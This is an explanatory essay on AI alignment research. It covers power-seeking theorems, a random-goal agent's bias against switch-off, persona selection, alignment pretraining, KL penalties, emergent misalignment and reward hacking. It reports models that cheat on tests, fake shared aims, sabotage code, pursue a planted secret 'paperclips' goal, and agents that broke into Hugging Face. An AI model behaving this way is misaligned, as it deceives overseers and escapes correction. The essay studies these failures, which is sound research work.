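Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "most" gives each rearrangement equal weight, though some may be more likely than others in practice. They also note that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so nobody should expect an arbitrary one, but that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

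Turner has since become much more critical of his two papers. After reading a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, he called both papers irrelevant counting arguments. He also regretted that the idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that want reward had led him to spend thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems. In his view, the numbers that researchers call "reward" control how strongly training adjusts a network's parameters, and the trained system needn't care about them. The 2022 paper already made this point in a footnote, and it offered only speculation that different reward settings would give a system different internal goals.

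The theorems remain correct, but if Turner is right about this, a count over reward functions isn't even a count over the goals that training might produce. Krakovna and Kramar consider only training-compatible goals, which avoids only part of the problem because they still draw uniformly from those goals.

### Random desires

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are drawn at random, and asks how much follows from this. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires come from a distribution that favours no outcome over any other. Sia can care about how she reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself.

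In a one-off decision, she is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. This is consistent with staying on winning in four orders out of six, because that result depends on the system being able to choose between A and B later. If a coin toss decides between them instead, the advantage disappears. When being off is worth 10, staying on is worth 2.5 on average, so switching off is better. When being off is worth 0, staying on is worth 7.5 on average and is better. When being off is worth 5, the two are equal. Each of these cases covers two of the six orders.

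Gallow therefore finds a bias towards having more choices later, which isn't the same as a bias towards survival. His example is repeated Russian roulette. In each round, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or accept a one-in-six chance of death and, if she survives, choose again. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires who can commit to a plan is much more likely to play in the first round than to take the safe option, because most of the available plans begin with playing.

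He finds two other biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In many simple cases, she is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them, because keeping them lets her pick her favourite outcome later. (Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the general claim behind this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), where they argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.)

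None of these biases makes a catastrophe likely by itself. Gallow gives the example of asking someone to pick a number between one and a billion. People like round numbers, so 500,000,000 is a more likely answer than 456,034, but it is still very unlikely. Similarly, even if Sia were more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, both could still be unlikely.

He also thinks it is reasonable to suspect that an AI system trained for a particular task is more likely to want to do that task than to want some other possible thing. He sets this suspicion aside to test the argument on its own terms, but a forecast about real systems has to account for it, because it affects how much weight each possible goal should get.

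### Results that survive unequal weights

A result about all possible goals can inform a forecast if it still holds under the weights that training gives those goals. One way to check is to work out how uneven the weights would have to be to reverse the result.

Suppose again that staying on gives a choice of n outcomes and switching off gives one. If no order of values is more than r times as likely as any other, the odds that switching off is best are at most r to n. With n = 1,000, training would have to make some orders more than a thousand times as likely as others before switching off could be more likely than not to be best. Under a simplicity prior, a difference of ten bits in description length is enough to produce a ratio that large. The weights would also have to favour orders in which switching off is best, and they might instead favour staying on even more strongly than the count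 does.

Some results don't depend on the weights. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) compares options by the *lotteries* they make available, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Suppose one option offers every lottery that another does, and also lets the agent shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will then choose the first option, because it can move some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Extra money or computing power might come close to meeting this condition if it helped with every goal and the agent gave up nothing to get it.

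Real choices are seldom like that, because they usually involve giving something up. Tarsney also considers a looser comparison, in which an option counts as more powerful if it offers a rearranged copy of the other option's lotteries plus others. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose the more powerful option as the other, but may not be more likely to. In his example, going up gives chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of three outcomes. Going down lets the agent choose between chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down offers more choice, but the agent will go up whenever it prefers the first outcome to the second, which happens half the time. The result also depends on treating all rearrangements as equally likely, so unequal weights can reverse it.

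Tarsney concludes that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that this may be of little use for prediction, since it is often impossible to say which option gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. He thinks predictions are more reliable for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome would lose very little of what its other options offered.

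Even then, the agent has to be willing to accept the harm that getting that power would do to its other goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that agents have several goals and won't always pursue one at the expense of the rest. A system might gain a great deal from disempowering humanity and still refuse to do it because it cares about what would happen to people. If training reliably produces that concern, we can't predict what the system will do from the fact that power is useful for most other goals.

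## What in AI training favours some goals over others

Whether a system ends up with that kind of concern for people depends on how developers train it. Most general-purpose AI systems today start as language models. Developers *pretrain* a network to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents, then adjust it in *post-training*, using example answers and reinforcement learning. Each stage makes some goals far more likely than others, so neither resembles a uniform draw from the possible goals. The favoured goals aren't always the ones developers want.

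### Pretraining on human text

To predict how a story continues, a network has to model its characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. A pretrained model finished the story with David giving her a lukewarm reference. It could hardly have done this without some representation of what David knew and wanted.

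They use *persona* to mean any character a model can simulate, such as a real person, a fictional one, or an AI from a film. On their account, post-training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the system behaves. Each training example acts as evidence about the Assistant, so training a model to give a certain answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes post-training in a similar way, and admits that "even those of us shaping it don't fully know" who the Assistant is.

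This account predicts that a system will sometimes show traits that nobody rewarded. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the opening of its reasoning themselves, including a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, so a model that has learned that the Assistant is an AI can pick up the goal from that writing.

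The researchers supplied the idea of a secret goal, so the result doesn't show that the model had one. But a uniform draw from all possible goals would almost never produce the goal of making paperclips. Pretraining favours goals that people have written about, including those they wrote about as warnings.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying the text about AI in a model's training data. They pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems facing high-stakes decisions behaved badly (for one model)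 or well (for the other).

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the AI's own. The misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, would always help with many different goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers held back the rest as a test.

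| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Stories about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to scenarios the documents didn't cover. Stories about badly behaved AIs had a small effect that didn't carry over.

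These differences shrank but didn't disappear when Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs. The model pretrained on text about badly behaved AIs now did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. They also found that most of the benefit of the good examples remained when they appeared only in the last tenth of pretraining.

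The experiment is good evidence that pretraining changes the prior that post-training starts from. It is weaker evidence about goals, because choosing between two written options is very different from carrying out a plan, and the models were too weak to attempt long tasks. The budget allowed only one pretraining run per condition, and post-training left out the reinforcement learning on checkable problems that leading developers now use.

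Marks and colleagues don't know how much of an AI system's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the underlying model might have alien goals of its own and play the Assistant only when doing so serves those goals, which would make it a schemer. At the other extreme, the model might simulate characters and have no goals apart from theirs.

In tests that gave post-trained models text without the usual conversation format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a request for a poem about cats as a fragment of a computer file and filled in the rest. Such results have been taken as evidence against the alien view, since the models show no sign of coherent goals of their own when they aren't playing the Assistant.

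Another of their experiments complicates this. A user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they would give it a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads, and ask it to help poison a city's water if it landed tails. The model then had to continue the user's message by filling in the result. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the pretrained version of the same model had no such bias. The Assistant's preference, which in this case is one developers would want, seems to have affected what the model wrote as the user.

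### Staying close to the starting model

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model earns rewards for the outputs it writes. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a given prompt, let a(y) be the starting model's probability of writing output y, q(y) the new model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(q, a).

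KL(q, a) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q(y)/a(y)) over outputs y sampled from the new model. It is zero if the model hasn't changed, and β sets how strongly training penalises any change.

As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain, the best possible result has a simple form:

p(y) = a(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

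where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute p into the objective, which becomes β × ln Z − β × KL(q, p). The first term doesn't depend on q. The divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when q and p are the same, so p is the unique best choice. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

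For any two outputs, Z cancels:

p(y₁)/p(y₂) = a(y₁)/a(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, and the outputs keep the ratio they had in the starting model.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example with five outputs, whose starting probabilities are 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%. The first three are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other two earn nothing. With β = 0.5, the optimal probabilities are about 17.6%, 38.8%, 31.7%, 6% and 6%. As β approaches zero, the probabilities of the wrong outputs also approach zero, and those of the correct ones approach 20%, 44% and 36%. The second output remains 2.2 times as likely as the first throughout.

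Without the penalty, every mixture of the three correct outputs earns the same full reward. The penalty favours mixtures closer to the starting model's habits. This departs strongly from uniformity, but it favours the intended goal only if the starting model already did.

#### Prompts outside training

Only prompts that appear in training affect the average reward and the penalty, so two networks can both match the formula's optimum on every training prompt and still behave differently on other prompts.

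Suppose the starting model acts as a helpful character nine times in ten and as a schemer the rest of the time, and both characters write identical answers in training. If training simply reweighted whole characters, the odds would stay nine to one however long it lasted. But the formula doesn't guarantee this, because a network that always acted as the schemer would write the same training answers and so receive the same reward and penalty. Which of these networks training produces depends on how changes to shared parameters affect answers to new prompts.

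#### How closely training follows the formula

A real network may be unable to represent the optimum exactly. Dymetman compares two approximations for the five-output example. One keeps the three correct outputs in their original proportions and is correct 93% of the time. The other produces the third output 88% of the time and is correct 98% of the time. If β is below about 0.06, the second scores higher, because its extra accuracy outweighs the penalty for losing almost all its variety. Dymetman argues that this is why reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards often leaves models with only a few ways of answering.

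*ARMOR* (2026) describes a related problem with the penalty for diverging from a reference model. The penalty is large when the new model writes things the reference model would seldom write, but small when it drops some of the reference model's valid answers. The new model can therefore settle on a few "shortcut" outputs, as long as the reference model already produced them. If a proxy goal is already common in the starting model, the penalty does little to remove it.

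The size of the effect varies a lot between tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tests the penalty on a model with half a billion parameters and compares it with rehearsing correct solutions found earlier in training. On the PantryPlan task, a strong penalty kept the variety of solutions near its original level, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time, compared with 79.7% for rehearsal. On the MathIR task, the same penalty reduced that success rate to 20.7%, while rehearsal reached 81.6%.

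Not all developers use the penalty. Dymetman cites recent work that recommends dropping it for long chains of reasoning, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that it often has much the same effect as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance.

Reinforcement learning may keep a model close to its starting point even without a penalty for moving away from it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a reward for success and no such penalty. Its scores on unrelated tests hardly fell. When they instead trained it to imitate example answers, it lost much more of its earlier ability for the same gain on the new task.

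Training on someone else's example answers can change a model much more than reinforcement learning does. One proposed explanation is that in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own outputs, so it mostly adjusts the probabilities of things it was already fairly likely to write.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the explanation on a small image network. Shown a handwritten digit, the network had to name any odd digit if it was odd and any even digit if it was even, so many different ways of answering were perfectly accurate. Reinforcement learning found one close to the network's starting behaviour, while imitating an arbitrary set of correct labels moved the network further away. When the researchers calculated the perfectly accurate set of labels closest to the starting model and trained on that, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Forgetting depended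 on how far the network moved from the starting model, whichever method moved it.

### Varied training situations

The CoinRun agent started from random parameters and learned without any human text, so its goal could come only from its training levels and its inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of these agents, varying how often the coin appeared in a random place. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the levels made a large difference, and doing so in more levels helped further.

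The agents trained only with the coin at the right-hand end also missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. So the intended goal had some influence on them even though the proxy had always worked in training.

An agent can keep pursuing a proxy even if the proxy sometimes fails during training. The researchers trained another agent, a mouse, to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner, the mouse learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, so that going to the corner sometimes failed. They were surprised that the mouse continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. They suggest that agents often learn proxies instead of the intended goal because proxies use simpler features or bring more frequent reward.

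In a variant of the maze, the mouse had to reach a yellow diagonal line. It was then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. The goals "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" had fit the training equally well, so a learner with no preference would have split its choices evenly. The mouse went to the gem 89% of the time. Colour was no better a guide than shape to what the developers wanted, so the preference must have come from the network, the training method or the way the mazes looked.

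The unintended goal can also be a means to the intended one. In a game that rewarded only opening chests, an agent trained where keys were scarce learned to value keys. When keys became plentiful, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless.

Varied training favours the intended goal over a proxy only if it includes situations where the two lead to different behaviour. Developers therefore have to think of the proxy or hope that training happens to include such situations. This is fairly easy in a game with one coin but harder for a system that does many kinds of work. Variety also doesn't rule out a schemer's goals, for the reason Byrnes gave.

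### Broad and narrow solutions

Even when several solutions fit the data, SGD may find one much more easily than the others. One source of this bias is the parameter-function map, described earlier. A language model's starting parameters also contain a lot of structure, which seems to matter too.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) showed that models that had already gone through safety training could become malicious after further training on examples of insecure code. They gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements about harming people or taking over the world. Researchers now call this *emergent misalignment*.

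A model can fit the insecure code in at least two ways. It could write bad code and otherwise behave as before, or it could become malicious in general. The training examples cover only code, so they don't distinguish between the two. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner et al., 2026) reports that a model can learn to misbehave only in the narrow domain, but the researchers had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. The general solution was more efficient, since it reached a lower training loss, and more stable, since it held up better when they perturbed it.

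In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the general solution by changing how training proceeds. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, making the size of its learning steps fall steadily, restart, or rise and fall in cycles. They then looked for a pair of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on general questions than the other. The differences were small, and shrank as they tested on more questions. In most of their experiments, the better a model learned the narrow task, the worse it behaved elsewhere.

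Training models on the lowest-rated human answers to chemistry questions caused more broad misalignment than training them on the highest-rated answers, but the highest-rated answers caused some too. This suggests that part of the effect may come from models forgetting their earlier safety training, which any further training can cause.

#### Inferring a character from examples

Marks and colleagues explain the broad solution in terms of personas. Someone who slips security flaws into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious and less likely to be an honest, competent assistant. A model learns from people's writing that these traits go together, so training it on such code also strengthens the associated traits. In a more innocent example they give, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to answer that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth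 century.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from training on the same code and changing only the request. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the model learns to write it but doesn't become broadly misaligned. This fits the explanation because a character who writes insecure code on request is just following instructions.

Marks and colleagues also describe research on GPT-4o that found a pattern of internal activity that increased in the misaligned models. Strengthening the pattern made misaligned answers more common, and weakening it made them rarer. It was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. So training seems to have made an existing character more prominent instead of building a malicious goal from nothing.

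This preference for broad traits can produce good or bad ones. A model could become more helpful in general because its training examples suggest a helpful character. The outcome depends on what the examples imply about the character who would produce them, and developers may not notice that they imply anything.

The result also bears on scheming. A narrow solution needs a switch that recognises the domain in which it applies, and SGD tended to avoid such solutions in these experiments. That supports Carlsmith's view that such switches aren't simple. But a schemer pursues the same goal throughout, so the experiments are less clear evidence against scheming than against narrow bad habits.

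#### Doubts about emergent misalignment

The effect may be less robust than early results suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but that this depended largely on a difference in answer length. When the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper also finds only limited evidence for stable internal signs of the effect.

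*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but its cause as contested. It cites work showing that the measured rate changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. A model that talks nonsense can therefore score badly without having acquired a bad goal. These objections weigh most against precise rates. They weigh less against the comparison in which the code stayed the same and only the request changed, since any loss of ability should have been similar in both cases.

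### Errors in the reward

In the examples so far, the intended goal could earn as much reward as its rivals. When the reward contains mistakes, a goal tied to the reward can earn more than the intended one, as with the coding system whose goal was to pass faulty tests. Developers call it *reward hacking* when a system gets a high score in a way they didn't intend.

The formula for the penalised optimum shows how easily a difference in reward can overwhelm a good starting point. Suppose the starting model cheats on one task in a thousand, each honest attempt earns 0.5, and each cheating attempt earns 1. With β = 0.05, the difference in reward multiplies the odds of cheating by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The starting odds of 999 to 1 against cheating become about 22 to 1 in favour. Penalising departures from a well-behaved model therefore preserves its behaviour only where the alternatives earn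 no more reward.

In real training, the model also has to find the cheat before the reward can strengthen it. MacDiarmid and co-authors, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), made this easier by teaching a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, some of which it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and it also cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage code. Safety training on ordinary conversations then made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it carried out tasks with tools.

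The researchers then kept the tasks and faulty rewards the same but told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour didn't develop. Marks and colleagues, who call this technique *inoculation prompting*, compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play rather than for bullying.

Reframing helps limit the damage, but it doesn't correct the reward. A model trained this way still cheats in training, so what it learns about getting a high score might carry over to tasks where nobody has permitted cheating. OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by finding out how the test's scorer worked.

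Errors in the reward favour unintended goals more directly than any other part of training does, and they favour a fairly specific group of goals. For example, wanting to pass tests helps a system exploit a faulty test, while wanting to make paperclips helps only if the system is already a schemer.

### Whether the pattern makes unwanted goals easier to correct

This evidence suggests that unwanted goals mostly resemble things people have written about, worked as proxies in training, or are close to whatever earned the reward. An optimist can take this as good news, because developers know which kinds of goals to look for.

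In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett and colleagues take roughly this view. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that AI systems have alien drives, citing examples of misbehaviour including blackmail in a test scenario, cheating on coding tasks, extreme flattery and antisemitic rants. Barnett and colleagues reply that every example is distinctly human. They also argue that such behaviour is rare and that developers have repeatedly reduced it by releasing models, observing problems and fixing them.

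Marks and colleagues give another reason to expect internal checks to work. If a model represents the Assistant's deception in much the same way as deception by characters in its training text, researchers can use ordinary text to learn what deception looks like inside the model, then search for it when the Assistant is talking. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. They also recommend adding good AI characters to the training text, as Tice and colleagues did. In Tice and colleagues' tests, though, this didn't prevent emergent misalignment, so later training may not preserve a good starting point.

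Human-like goals aren't necessarily safe. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues points out that people have many conflicting preferences, and that a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be disastrous. Human-like goals are easier to recognise, but their danger also depends on the system's power.

The second reading is more worrying. If unwanted goals tend to concern the reward, reinforcement learning may increasingly select systems that care about scores, tests and the people or programs that do the scoring as it becomes a larger part of training. Such systems would look good on the measures that developers use to decide whether a correction has worked.

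Marks and colleagues describe how this could happen without any single persona wanting reward. Suppose developers train a model to keep users engaged. It might learn to try different personas and switch to whichever one holds the user's attention. Each persona would seem familiar, but the switching between them would act as a drive for engagement. Researchers who examined only the Assistant's character could miss this drive.

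Goal-directed behaviour can also develop without human text. Networks have become superhuman at chess and Go through reinforcement learning from random starting values, with no examples of human play. Nobody knows how much reinforcement learning a language model can undergo before the goals it learns that way outweigh the characters it learned from human text.

Barnett and colleagues think people are too quick to set aside the evidence from current models. They compare suspecting that a friendly AI is hiding its motives to suspecting that a colleague who brings in home-made cookies plans to poison the office. Without specific evidence of a plot, nobody would take the suspicion about the colleague seriously, even though one could say that most possible goals involving cookies aren't generous.

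This is a good reply to a bare count of possible goals. But it works for the colleague partly because we have long experience of people who bring in cookies, including what they do when nobody is watching. Our experience of AI systems comes from current models. Another commenter argues that Barnett and colleagues are wrong to demand empirical evidence of some risks in advance, because a system may not show the relevant behaviour until it is capable enough to deceive its developers.

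Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the persona account will hold up as post-training increases. They expect much more post-training to give models more opportunity to learn goals that don't belong to any persona. But developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues' impression is that the persona account became no worse at predicting how AI assistants behave.
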